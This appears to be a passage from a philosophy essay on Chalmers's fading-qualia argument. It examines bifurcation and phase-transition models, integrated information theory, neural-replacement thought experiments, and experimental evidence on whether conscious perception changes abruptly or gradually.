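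In a toy model, the rounding of a phase transition quickly becomes too small to see as the number of molecules grows. Suppose that *N* molecules are always either all in phase A or all in phase B, and let *x* be the free energy per molecule of A minus that of B, in units of *kT*. The molecules spend a fraction 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*Nx*</sup>) of their time in A. At *x* = 0.01, a hundred molecules spend 27 per cent of their time in A, while ten thousand spend a fraction of less than 10<sup>−43</sup> there.

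If a brain worked like this, with each of *N* replacements raising *x* by 1/*N*, the share of time in A would fall from 99 to 1 per cent over about nine replacements, whether the brain had a million neurons or a hundred billion. No single neuron would account for the whole change, and every law involved would be smooth. There is no evidence that experience obeys such a formula. The example only shows that many parts acting together can produce a nearly abrupt change without the brute discontinuity that Chalmers finds implausible.

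Philosophers of physics disagree about how to interpret the infinite limit. Craig Callender pointed out a conflict between three claims that physicists seem to accept: real systems have finitely many parts, they undergo phase transitions, and a phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) traces the conflict to a further mathematical fact, that the thermodynamic functions of finite systems have no singularities. It adds that although one can hardly deny that real phase transitions occur, one can plausibly deny that they are singularities.

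Callender thinks those who argue from phase transitions that thermodynamics is irreducible take its singularities too seriously. One could then redefine phase transitions so that finite systems can have them, or conclude that they were never a natural kind. Robert Batterman, by contrast, has argued that phase transitions are real physical discontinuities and that physicists need the infinite limit to represent them. Jeremy Butterfield's *Less is Different* (2011) describes the controversy as being about whether the limit is physically real and whether emergence requires a singular limit. A related paper, *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011), notes that most systems have no well-defined infinite limit and that some physicists have developed accounts of phase transitions without it.

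If Batterman is right, smooth laws give rise to discontinuities in nature, and the footnote is wrong about boiling water. However, it is hard to see at what number of molecules a discontinuity would first appear. The curve is steeper for ten thousand molecules than for a hundred, but it is smooth for both and for any larger finite number. Callender's reading therefore seems better supported, and on that reading the footnote is literally true of a brain with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons.

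### Where a system ends up

So far we have considered a system's state at a given time, or its average state under given conditions. The state it finally settles into can depend discontinuously on physical conditions, even if the system is finite and its laws are smooth.

If a ball starts a small distance *d* from the top of a ridge between two valleys, its distance from the top at first grows roughly as *de*<sup>*t*</sup>, in suitable units of time. It therefore takes a time of about ln(1/*d*) to get one unit away, which is 7 if *d* is a thousandth of a unit and 14 if it is a millionth. At any fixed time, two balls that started on opposite sides of the top are still close together if they started close enough. But they will come to rest in different valleys however close they started, so the final resting place is a discontinuous function of the starting point.

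FitzHugh described thresholds of this type in several early models of the nerve membrane. He noted that they can be recognised by a delay before the response, which grows without limit as the stimulus approaches the threshold. Aides's other counterexample is also of this type. He imagines a Chinese vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre, or even one molecule, at a time. At some cut the rope fails and the vase smashes. The vase's height changes continuously over time as it falls, but if we compare ropes that differ by one fibre and wait long enough, we find either a whole vase or a broken one. Chalmers could reply that a rope close to its breaking point takes longer to give way, so at a fixed moment the heights might still vary continuously from rope to rope. That reply is a reasonable defence of the footnote, but a weak reason to deny that one fibre can determine whether the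 vase breaks.

The footnote thus shows that if the laws are smooth, a system's state at a given moment depends continuously on its earlier state and its make-up. It doesn't show that the state the system eventually settles into also depends continuously on them. Experience might depend on that settled state, for instance if a system can switch between two stable states. A tiny replacement could then cause a large physical change that ends the experience, even if the law connecting physical states with experience is continuous.

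An opponent who takes this route faces a further difficulty, because every system in the series has the same functional organization as Dave. Its neurons and chips go through states that correspond to his, so if Dave's brain settles into one pattern of firing, Joe's and Robot's do too. The large physical change would have to occur in something that the functional description leaves out, such as the chemistry inside the cells, without changing any signal between them.

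## Models in which experience stops abruptly

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that qualia could disappear suddenly. They say Chalmers falls into a "gradualist trap" by assuming that experience could end abruptly only if something else also changed abruptly. In their view, we usually want to know where a system spends most of its time, and an infinitesimal change can alter that.

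### Stable states, bifurcations and hysteresis

A ball in a tray with two dips and a low ridge between them can rest at the bottom of either dip. It rolls back after a small push, so each of these states is *stable*. The ball can also balance on top of the ridge, but the slightest push makes it roll off, so that state is *unstable*.

Suppose the ball is in the left dip and someone slowly tilts the tray to the right. The tilt is a *control parameter*, a quantity that someone varies slowly from outside the system to see how it responds. As the tilt increases, the left dip gets shallower and its lowest point moves towards the top of the ridge. At 10 degrees, say, the two points meet and disappear, leaving an unbroken downward slope, and the ball rolls into the right dip.

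A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states as a control parameter passes a critical value. In a *fold* or *saddle-node* bifurcation, a stable and an unstable state merge and vanish, as they do in the tray.

If the tray returns to 9 degrees, the left dip reappears but the ball stays on the right. A symmetrical tray would have to tilt 10 degrees to the left to bring the ball back. This is called *hysteresis*, which means that the system switches at one value of the control parameter on the way out and at another on the way back. Between those two values, the ball's position depends on the tray's earlier tilts as well as its current one.

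Folds are common. *A geometrical perspective on development* (2023) uses them to describe sudden qualitative changes in biological development. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) cites a theorem about systems that, like the ball, always move downhill. Varying a single parameter of such a system typically produces only two kinds of bifurcation. One is the fold, and the other changes which resting states the downhill paths connect, without creating or destroying any of those states.

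### An equation for vividness

Sebastián and Martínez imagine that the vividness of a person's experience, *H*, changes over time according to the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*<sup>3</sup> − *H*<sup>5</sup>.

Mogensen explains that *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain. The model needs *L* to take negative values, so we should think of it as a rescaled count. The term *H*<sup>3</sup> makes vividness reinforce itself, and −*H*<sup>5</sup> stops it from growing without limit.

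Vividness is at rest when the right-hand side is zero. This happens if *H* = 0, or if *L* + *H*<sup>2</sup> − *H*<sup>4</sup> = 0, which gives

*H*<sup>2</sup> = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*))/2.

If *L* is between −0.25 and 0, there are two positive solutions. The right-hand side of the original equation is positive between them and negative above the larger one, so *H* moves towards the larger solution from both sides, and that solution is stable. By the same reasoning, *H* moves away from the smaller one, which acts like the ridge in the tray.

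| *L* | Stable vivid state | Unstable state in between | Is *H* = 0 stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | none | no |
| 1 | 1.27 | none | no |
| 0 | 1.00 | none | no |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 | yes |
| −0.2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | yes |
| −0.25 | the two states merge at 0.71 | | yes |
| −0.3 | none | none | yes |

Suppose *L* is 2 for Dave and −1 for Robot, and falls evenly over 10<sup>11</sup> replacements. Vividness declines slowly until 75 per cent of the neurons are gone and *L* reaches −0.25. The next replacement removes the vivid resting state, and the system "falls off a cliff", in words that Mogensen quotes from the article. *H* then falls towards 0, the only resting state left.

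Putting the last neuron back would not restore the experience. The vivid resting state would exist again, but *H* would already be near 0, which is also a stable resting state. *H* would stay there until surgeons had put back about 8.3 billion neurons, enough to raise *L* above 0. Even then, something would have to nudge *H* upwards, because zero vividness would still be a resting state, though no longer a stable one.

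So Chalmers's experimenter could end Dave's experience of the basketball game by switching from one neuron to its replacement chip, but could not restore it by switching back. It would still be strange for a single neuron to make such a large difference.

### How sudden the fall would be

Vividness falls from 1.41 to 0.71 by the time *L* reaches −0.25, so just before the jump the person's experience is half as vivid as Dave's. This person is a version of Joe, so Chalmers's objection to fading qualia still applies. The model combines moderate fading with a sudden end.

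We can reduce the fading by replacing *H*<sup>3</sup> and *H*<sup>5</sup> with *H*<sup>21</sup> and *H*<sup>41</sup>. The jump still comes at *L* = −0.25, but vividness falls by only about 7 per cent between *L* = 2 and the jump. Few people would be baffled that Joe overlooked so small a loss. So the mathematics allows a nearly pure case of suddenly disappearing qualia, although this equation was chosen to produce one.

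The time that the fall takes is a bigger difficulty. If *L* is a small distance *m* below the critical value, we can rewrite the original equation as

d*H*/d*t* = −*H*[(*H*<sup>2</sup> − ½)<sup>2</sup> + *m*].

When *H*<sup>2</sup> is close to ½, the bracket is close to *m*, so *H* hardly changes. The system therefore stays for a while near where the vivid resting state used to be. Getting past this region takes about π/√*m* units of time, which is 31 units if *m* is 0.01 and 314 if *m* is 0.0001.

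In the series from Dave to Robot, each replacement lowers *L* by only 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. If the surgeons stop at the first replacement that takes *L* past the critical value, vividness takes at least 570,000 time units to fall. If a unit is a millisecond, the person spends nearly ten minutes at about half of Dave's vividness before it drops much further. Sebastián and Martínez describe the periods between settled states as comparatively short, which is right for most values of *L*. But the smaller the replacement that takes *L* past the critical value, the longer this period can be.

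Random disturbances would make the experience end sooner. At *L* = −0.24, for example, *H* has a stable state at 0.77 and an unstable one at 0.63, so any disturbance that pushes *H* below 0.63 ends the experience. In a noisy brain, the end would come at a slightly unpredictable point in the series, just as a nerve fibre fires somewhat unpredictably near its threshold.

Once *H* has left the region around 0.71, it passes through the fainter values at a rate that hardly depends on *m*. It spends about three units of time between 20 and 30 per cent of Dave's vividness, but the equation doesn't fix the length of a unit. If a unit is a millisecond, nobody has time to form a judgment about such a faint experience, but if it is a minute, Joe has about three minutes to look at the uniforms and call them dazzling. Mogensen therefore objects that we can't call the change fast or slow without further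 assumptions.

*H* never reaches exactly 0. When it is small, it halves about every 2.8 units of time, so it stays positive. Since Mogensen takes any *H* above 0 to mean that there is experience, the person would always have some, however faint. Sebastián and Martínez could reply that experience needs a minimum vividness, or that noise soon swamps such tiny values. But if there is a minimum, experience stops when its vividness is already very low, as it does on the fading horn of Chalmers's dilemma.

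Mogensen also argues that the model doesn't conflict with Chalmers's claim that magnitudes depend continuously on one another. In the model, *H* changes continuously over time, while the stability of certain values of *H* changes abruptly. Mogensen thinks that stability is arguably not a magnitude. This seems too quick, because the value at which *H* eventually settles is a magnitude, and it jumps from 0.71 to 0 as *L* passes −0.25. The model is consistent with Chalmers's claim if the claim is about vividness at a given moment, but it is a counterexample if the claim is about the vividness that a person with a given brain ends up with.

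### Whether vividness could obey such an equation

Mogensen's main complaint is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows an equation of this kind. They say only that we shouldn't assume it doesn't. We can see how much this matters by dropping the last term and changing the sign of *H*<sup>3</sup>:

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* − *H*<sup>3</sup>.

When *L* is positive, the stable state is now *H* = √*L*. Vividness starts at 1.41 when *L* is 2, as before, but it is 1 when *L* is 1, 0.1 when *L* is 0.01, and 0 when *L* is 0. There is no jump and no hysteresis, and Joe could remain at any degree of faintness because each is a stable state. This equation therefore gives fading qualia, whereas the previous one gave suddenly disappearing qualia, and no experiment has shown which is closer to the truth.

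The theorem about folds doesn't settle the choice either, because it covers only typical systems. A system in which zero vividness is always a resting state isn't typical in the theorem's sense. Among such systems, a smooth decline to zero is as typical as a jump.

This may be enough for Sebastián and Martínez's purposes. Chalmers says that qualia could disappear suddenly only if the laws of nature were discontinuous, and a single coherent model in which they do so under smooth laws would refute that. Such a model doesn't make a sudden end likely, though. Anyone who claims that Robot lacks experience, and that this is no surprise, needs evidence that experience depends on a strongly self-reinforcing process.

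They also need to say what the process is. *H* can't be the strength of some pattern of signals, because the chips would reproduce the pattern. Mogensen considers the suggestion that consciousness requires some variable to be at a stable value. He replies that it isn't clear which variable's stability could change while the functional organization stays the same. The variable can't be *H* itself, because someone with a positive value of *H* has experience whether or not that value is stable.

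Hysteresis makes the question more pressing. Two people could each have 70 per cent chips, so that *L* is −0.1 for both. The first reached that point from Dave's end of the series and has a vividness of 0.94, while the second reached it from Robot's end and has none. If *H* is a physical quantity, such as the concentration of some substance, a physical difference between the brains explains the difference in experience. But then the substance has to sustain itself in one brain and not the other without affecting any signals. If *H* isn't physical, two people could be physically identical while only one of them had any experience.

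### Measuring integration

*Integrated information theory* (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with integrated information, measured by a number called Φ (phi). Φ is roughly how much a system's parts together determine one another's past and future states, beyond what they do separately. It can change while the system goes on doing the same things.

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) explains how the calculation works. We start with a set of elements, their current states, and the rules by which they affect one another. From these we work out the probability of each possible past and future state of the system, given its current state. The more these probabilities differ from what we would expect without knowing the current state, the more information the system generates. We then cut the system in two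 and see how much of that information is lost. Of the many possible cuts, the theory uses the one that loses the least.

A simplified version of the measure, based only on past states, illustrates the idea. Suppose two switches, A and B, are each on or off, and at every tick each copies the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, then one tick earlier A was off and B was on. The current state rules out three of four equally likely pasts, which is two bits of information. If the connections are cut so that each switch receives random input instead, neither switch's current state gives any information about its own past. The cut destroys both bits, so Φ is 2.

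If each switch copies *itself* instead, the past state can again be worked out completely from the current state, which gives two bits. But cutting between the switches changes nothing, because each switch's past can still be worked out from its own current state. So Φ is 0, and under the theory the switches are two separate things.

If two of the copying pairs have no connection between them, each pair still has a Φ of 2, but the group of four has a Φ of 0, because a cut between the pairs loses nothing. IIT's defenders expect an ordinary computer to break up in a similar way, into many small units with little integration, whatever program it runs.

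Feedback is important for the same reason. In a *feed-forward* system, signals travel in one direction only. Later versions of the theory cut connections in a single direction. A feed-forward system can always be divided into two parts so that no signals flow from one part to the other in one direction, so cutting the connections in that direction loses nothing and Φ is 0. But as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, a feed-forward system can carry out any input-output function. So on this theory, a system without experience could match any behaviour of a conscious one.

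*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that behave the same way and go through the same sequence of internal states, but divide into integrated units differently. In one of them, unit A feeds B and C but receives nothing back, so the network as a whole has no integration. According to the theory, the three networks don't have the same experiences.

The three networks aren't necessarily functional isomorphs in Chalmers's sense, because he requires the *parts* to have the same causal relations, and the wiring between the parts differs. So whether IIT contradicts organizational invariance depends on how the surgeons replace Dave's neurons.

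### Chips in the head and programs in a computer

Chalmers's original series replaces each neuron with a chip and connects the chips as the neurons were connected. IIT gives no general reason to expect experience to disappear here. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if it met the theory's requirements and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch expect an electronic device with brain-like connections and dynamics to be conscious.

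They say the opposite about a conventional computer that simulates the same brain. The computer's processor carries out instructions one after another and stores the results in memory. Two simulated neurons may affect each other, but the transistors that represent them are not connected as the neurons were. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise argues that simulating recursion and integration on a serial computer doesn't reproduce the cause-effect structure that IIT requires. In *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness*, Graham Findlay and colleagues apply the theory to a simple stored-program computer that simulates another small system. They argue that the two can be functionally equivalent without having equivalent experiences.

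Chalmers would count a detailed enough simulation as a functional isomorph. He allows any division of a system into components, so the part of memory that stores a neuron's state could be one, provided that it affects the other parts in the right pattern. Defenders of IIT reply that this pattern exists only under an outside observer's description, and that experience depends on what the physical parts do to one another. The two sides disagree about which causal relations matter, but only for brains rebuilt with different wiring.

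Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, changes the replacement series to produce such a brain. Tiny robots replace the neurons one at a time. Each robot sends the signals its neuron would have received to an external computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. When two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, their connection moves there too. The brain's physical feedback loops therefore disappear bit by bit, while the person's behaviour stays the same.

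Shanahan considers three outcomes: experience vanishes at a threshold, fades gradually, or persists. He says that Tononi and Koch's view implies gradual fading, because Φ falls as more of the brain moves to the computer and is negligible by the end. This would be right if experience depended only on the Φ of the whole brain, but IIT has a further rule, which Shanahan himself describes, that can end the whole brain's experience while its Φ is still well above zero.

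### Only the largest value counts

Your brain has some value of Φ, but so does your brain minus one neuron, and so does each half of your brain. If all of these were conscious, your skull would contain an enormous number of overlapping minds. IIT rules this out with its *exclusion* postulate. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), a conscious system is one that integrates more information than any of its subsystems or any larger system that contains it.

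The brain's two hemispheres, which are connected by a thick bundle of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum, show how the rule can produce a jump. In a passage that Cerullo quotes, Tononi says that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one large conscious system into two, each with a Φ not much lower than the original's.

Suppose that the whole brain has a Φ of 10.0 and each hemisphere has 9.9. These numbers are invented, since nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. The whole brain has the largest value, so it is conscious and the hemispheres aren't conscious separately. Now suppose surgeons reroute a few of the connecting fibres through a computer. The signals still arrive on time, but the whole brain's Φ drops to 9.8. Each hemisphere still has 9.9, which is now higher than the whole brain's value, so there are two conscious subjects instead of one.

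A 2 per cent drop in one quantity would end one experience and start two others. Dave would go on describing the basketball game as before, but presumably no single subject would experience the whole court any more, because each hemisphere receives most of its visual input from the opposite side of the scene.

The amount of integration in the system with the largest Φ barely changes, falling from 10.0 to 9.9. More generally, if the Φ of every candidate system varies continuously, so does the largest Φ, because two systems have equal Φ at the moment one overtakes the other. But which system has the largest Φ changes abruptly, and so do the boundaries and contents of experience.

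The amount of experience would drop suddenly only if the rivals were weaker. Suppose that as Shanahan's surgeons move Dave's brain to the computer, the Φ of the whole brain falls evenly from 10 to 0, while a small part that they move last keeps a Φ of 2 throughout. The whole brain stays conscious until its Φ drops to 2, when 80 per cent of the work is done. Just past that point, its Φ is still almost 2, but it has no experience because the small part now has a higher Φ. Dave's experience therefore fades to a fifth of its original amount and then stops. Like Sebastián and Martínez's equation, the rule combines fading with sudden disappearance. Halfway through, Dave is in Joe's position, with a Φ of 5 while saying that nothing has changed.

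Unlike their equation, IIT has no hysteresis, because Φ depends on how the system is now and the comparison between candidates starts afresh at each moment. If the surgeons restore the last few fibres, the whole brain's Φ goes back above 9.9 and the brain becomes a single subject again. An experimenter could therefore switch Dave's unified experience on and off with a small group of fibres, much as Chalmers describes.

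### Is the rule a brute discontinuity?

IIT has an answer to Chalmers's objection that any cut-off would be arbitrary. The switch between the whole brain and its hemispheres happens when their values of integrated information are equal, so anyone who could calculate those values could predict it.

His complaint about a jump in the laws of nature is harder to answer. Physical systems do sometimes jump when the ranking of two competing states changes. *A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks* (2026) finds that a mathematical model of memory can jump this way between widely separated states, even though the old state hasn't yet become unstable. The paper compares this to a first-order phase transition such as boiling. This resembles IIT's rule more closely than a fold does, because the whole brain's integration hasn't collapsed when it loses its experience. At 9.8,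 it would still be conscious if the hemispheres didn't have higher values.

When water boils, its molecules move from one state to the other, and smooth laws explain why nearly all of them end up in the favoured state. But when a hemisphere overtakes the whole brain, no signal or energy passes from one to the other, and the neurons carry on as before. The jump comes entirely from the rule that links physical systems to experience. If that rule is a basic law, it contains a kind of discontinuity that Chalmers says we find nowhere else.

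A defender of IIT could accept this and say that the rule has independent support. The theory derives it from an axiom about experience: at any moment each person has a single experience with definite borders. Cerullo objects that this turns a fact about what experience is like into a claim about which physical systems can have any. He reports Eric Schwitzgebel's case of a tiny organism that becomes part of someone's brain. If the brain and the organism together have a slightly higher Φ than the brain alone, the brain alone is no longer conscious, so the person immediately loses consciousness. The case is less troubling than this description suggests, since one could equally say that the person continues with a slightly larger brain. The case of the hemispheres is harder to redescribe in this way, because one subject can't be the same as two.

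Ties are a further problem. Moon and Pae ask how the theory should apply when a large part of the brain and a few neurons in the visual cortex have exactly the same highest value. They conclude that the theory needs a principled way to choose between them. Exact ties can't be dismissed as too unlikely to matter, because one occurs whenever Φ changes continuously and a different system comes to have the highest value. For example, if the whole brain's Φ falls continuously from 10.0 to 9.8 while the hemispheres stay at 9.9, it must equal 9.9 at some point. Without a rule for ties, the theory's account of the change is incomplete at that point.

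IIT specifies exactly where experience changes suddenly and why, which most versions of the idea cannot do. But it does so by building the discontinuity into the law, and anyone who shares Chalmers's expectation that basic laws are continuous will count that against the theory.

### What would Tononi say if he were the patient?

Shanahan has another argument against IIT's verdict on simulated brains. He imagines that surgeons secretly move Tononi's brain to a computer, neuron by neuron. Twin Tononi behaves exactly as Tononi would, still defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan revealing that his biological neurons are inactive.

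Twin Tononi can reject the scan, give up his claim to be conscious, or give up his belief that simulated brains lack experience. Shanahan thinks he would give up the belief about simulated brains, since Tononi and Koch call their own consciousness the one fact they are certain of. To keep their theory, the real Tononi and Koch would have to say that Twin Tononi is wrong and feels nothing.

They could say that without contradiction. Twin Tononi's behaviour follows from the way the surgeons built him, and he would protest in the same words whether or not he had experiences. So his change of mind isn't evidence that he is conscious. But it is a problem for anyone who relies on their own certainty that they are conscious, because Tononi's reasons for being certain are word for word the ones his twin gives.

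Shanahan explains why the theory can't easily separate the two. If Tononi knows that he is conscious, and his consciousness consists in high Φ, then his high Φ should help to cause his claim to be conscious. But nobody makes that claim by measuring the integration of their own brain. The same sequence of signals leads Tononi and his twin to say the same words, although Φ is high in one and low in the other. The objection applies equally to other theories on which two systems can work the same way but differ in experience, including any version of Sebastián and Martínez's model in which *H* has no effect on the signals.

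Shanahan then imagines that the surgeons can reverse the procedure. They switch Tononi to the simulation, torture him, and switch him back to his biological brain. According to IIT, nobody felt the torture, though the restored Tononi seems to remember it. The surgeons then offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memory before they switch him back. If he believed the theory, he would expect to earn the money without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that even its most committed supporter would accept.

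A refusal would show less than Shanahan suggests. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a simulation feels nothing could sensibly turn down $10,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of being tortured. The offer tests how confident people are in the theory, not just whether they think it is probably true.

Cerullo uses a similar set-up against IIT. His robots stay in the brain and deliver output to the neighbouring cells, but a feed-forward program on a conventional computer does the calculations and sends the results by radio. He says the mixture of neurons and robots would have a Φ of zero, so the person would have fading qualia. This is doubtful for the early stages, because when only a few neurons are gone, the rest still form feedback loops with one another and Φ could remain high. His argument is more convincing for the final stage, when no living neurons are left to form loops.

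Cerullo also describes fading differently from Chalmers. In Cerullo's version, the person would be *aware* that their experience was fading but unable to report it or act on it, whereas Chalmers's Joe sincerely believes that his experience is as vivid as ever. Cerullo's version is close to Searle's account of the patient's point of view. Since the whole brain is functionally the same as before, this private awareness could have no effect on anything the person says, decides or works out. Under IIT, Φ falls as the surgeons remove the feedback loops, but the theory doesn't clearly predict that the person would notice.

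## What brain experiments show about abrupt and gradual transitions

Sebastián and Martínez did not derive their equation from brain measurements, so it doesn't show whether experience ever starts or stops abruptly in practice. Neuroscientists have looked for abrupt changes as people notice a faint stimulus, fall asleep or go under anaesthesia. In each case something changes gradually, such as the loudness of a sound or the dose of a drug, and researchers test whether brain activity and the person's reports also change gradually.

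### Seeing a word or missing it

When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the second if it appears less than about half a second after the first. Psychologists call this the *attentional blink*. In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) asked people to rate how visible a target word had been during the blink. The scale allowed for partly visible words, but participants used it in an all-or-none way. They either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or didn't detect it at all.

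Dehaene explains such results with the *global neuronal workspace* theory. Many brain areas process a word at the same time, but the person becomes aware of it only if the information reaches a wide network of areas that share it and keep it active. These areas excite one another, so if enough of them become active, activity suddenly spreads through the network and rises to a high level. If too few do, the activity dies away. Supporters call the sudden spread *ignition*.

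Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients while words flashed on a screen. In some trials, a second image shown close in time to the word, called a mask, kept the patients from seeing the word. The masked words still affected many brain areas, mostly in the first 300 milliseconds, but activity in distant areas was not synchronized. When there was no mask, four separate markers of conscious processing appeared together. This fits the theory, but the mask also changes the stimulus. A better test is to present the same stimulus many times and compare the trials in which people notice it with those in which they don't.

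### Hearing a vowel with nothing to report

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with sounds. They played 20 people a 200-millisecond vowel at five levels of loudness relative to a background noise, from below the threshold of hearing to above it, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG).

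Average brain activity can't show whether the response to a sound switches on abruptly or grows gradually. Suppose a signal is 0 when a listener misses a vowel and 10 when she hears it. If she hears half the vowels, the average is 5, just as it would be if every vowel produced a signal of 5. But the switching signal varies far more from trial to trial. Its standard deviation is 5 when she hears half the vowels and only about 1 when she hears 99 per cent of them, so a switch should make the variability peak at the threshold of hearing.

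The EEG signals had no such peak for the first 200 milliseconds. They had one between about 250 and 700 milliseconds, when the signals at the threshold fell into a high group and a low group. When listeners reported hearing little or nothing, the signal hardly depended on the vowel's loudness. Audibility ratings also fell into two groups, one around zero and the other above the middle of the scale. Sergent and colleagues could predict from the EEG alone whether a listener would report a vowel. Given one heard and one unheard vowel, their method would rank the two correctly more than three-quarters of the time.

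The ratings are weaker evidence than the EEG. Listeners had to use the left half of the scale if they doubted that there had been a vowel and the right half if they were certain. The scale therefore measured confidence as well as audibility, and confidence may rise more abruptly than audibility.

Reporting a sound also requires a decision, which might cause the switch in the EEG. Sergent and colleagues therefore played the vowels to the same people in a separate session where they didn't have to report them. The P300, a late brain wave that workspace theorists had proposed as a sign of consciousness, disappeared. But other late activity remained, and it still switched between high and low. Five more participants, who heard pure tones instead of vowels, showed the same pattern.

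At random moments in this session, listeners were asked what was on their minds. They chose "the sound" 19 per cent of the time, and the late activity helped predict when they did. However, someone can hear a fridge humming while thinking about dinner, so the high signals may mark the vowels that caught a listener's attention, and she may have faintly experienced others. Cohen (2024) describes a related limitation as the "bored monkey problem": a subject with no task may still think about the stimulus, so removing the report doesn't isolate perception from thought.

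The experiment gives good evidence that *conscious access* is abrupt. A person has conscious access to information when it enters their current stream of thought and they can report it. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* describes a dispute over whether experience can occur without access. Ned Block argues that it can, while Dehaene and colleagues challenge the evidence. If Block is right, an abrupt change in access could leave experience unchanged or reduce it only slightly.

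Even for access, the results fit a mixture of abrupt and gradual change. Once a vowel produces a high signal, a louder vowel can produce a higher one. Sebastián and Martínez's equation for vividness similarly combines abrupt and gradual change.

### A model of ignition

In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) built a computer model of ignition from measured connections between 40 areas of the macaque cortex. When they gave the model's primary visual area a weak stimulus for 50 milliseconds, activity there rose roughly in proportion to the stimulus and then fell back. In parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, activity either climbed to about 40 impulses per second after about 200 milliseconds or returned to near its resting level.

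They also studied a simplified version with only one area. Excitation in this version has stable levels near 0 and 0.5 on the model's scale, and an unstable level near 0.2. The stimulus briefly removes the low stable level, so excitation starts to climb. When the stimulus stops, the low level returns. If excitation has passed 0.2 by then, it continues to the high level. Otherwise, it falls back. Two runs with identical stimuli can end differently because of random noise.

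The model is evidence that a cortex wired this way could switch. It isn't independent evidence that real brains do, because Klatzmann and colleagues adjusted it to have two stable levels in one frontal area. They did not choose how many areas would switch. That number, about 17, came from the connections. The model also led to the prediction that the share of slower NMDA receptors, relative to the fast AMPA type, should fall from sensory areas to areas that combine information. Measurements of macaque brains confirmed this, with a correlation of −0.81 between an area's place in that order and its NMDA share.

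That correlation supports the model's account of the circuits, but not the assumption that ignition makes a monkey aware. Klatzmann and colleagues count late activity in the frontal area as detection. They acknowledge that the model could still explain the brain activity even if the workspace theory is wrong about consciousness.

A network that can switch is more sensitive in some states than in others. In *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017) found that brain activity settled onto the same path despite small differences in the brain's state before a stimulus, but larger differences could switch it to a path that went with unconscious processing. We would expect this if small differences matter only when the brain is already close to the threshold.

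### Scales that have a middle

Many other experiments have found gradual transitions. A 2024 review, *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, lists four studies in which awareness of an image was all-or-none and seven in which it had intermediate levels. The review also notes that Sergent and Dehaene's scale had 21 categories, with labels only on the two at the ends. Participants had to work out for themselves what the other 19 meant.

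Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale from people's own descriptions. *Seeing without Seeing?* recounts that participants saw simple shapes for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and chose how to grade their clarity. All of them wanted more than two grades, and they largely agreed on four: "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". A brief glimpse is a feeling that something appeared, without any idea what. People who reported clearer experiences tended to identify the shapes faster and more accurately, so the middle ratings were informative. Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, responded to Sergent and Dehaene by comparing different methods of report.

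*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* criticizes this scale's wording as ambiguous. For example, the top rating requires both an unambiguous experience and "no doubt in one's answer", which again mixes experience with confidence. Researchers can also lose the intermediate levels during analysis. According to *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception*, some EEG studies used the four-point scale but then merged its ratings, in one case into two.

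The task may matter as much as the scale. In *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, Windey and Cleeremans (2015) propose a *levels of processing* hypothesis, in which awareness of simple features such as colour is gradual, while awareness of meaning is all-or-none. For example, a reader may see the strokes of a printed word more or less clearly, but either recognizes the word or doesn't. This could explain why Sergent and Dehaene found a sharp divide using words, while Ramsøy and Overgaard did not find one using shapes.

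EEG studies offer some support for gradual transitions. *Neural electrophysiological correlates of detection and identification awareness* describes an experiment in which Tagliabue and colleagues asked people to judge whether a striped pattern was light or dark. An early brain response to the pattern grew steadily from the lowest awareness rating to the highest. For *Task requirements affect the neural correlates of consciousness*, researchers showed pairs of letters for 33 milliseconds, keeping the stimulus the same while changing the task. People judged either whether the letters were identical or whether they belonged to the same class, vowels or consonants. As the title indicates, the brain activity associated with awareness depended on the task.

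Sergent and colleagues found an abrupt transition in awareness with pure tones, where listeners only had to tell a high pitch from a low one. If the levels-of-processing hypothesis holds for hearing as it does for vision, awareness of pitch should have been gradual. This control had only five participants, so it casts doubt on the hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

Experiments without rating scales also give conflicting results. In some, participants reproduce what they saw, for instance by picking the target's colour from a wheel. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* treats the answers as a mixture of guesses and perceptions. The delay between the two targets changed how often people perceived the second one, but not how precisely they perceived it, which suggests an abrupt transition.

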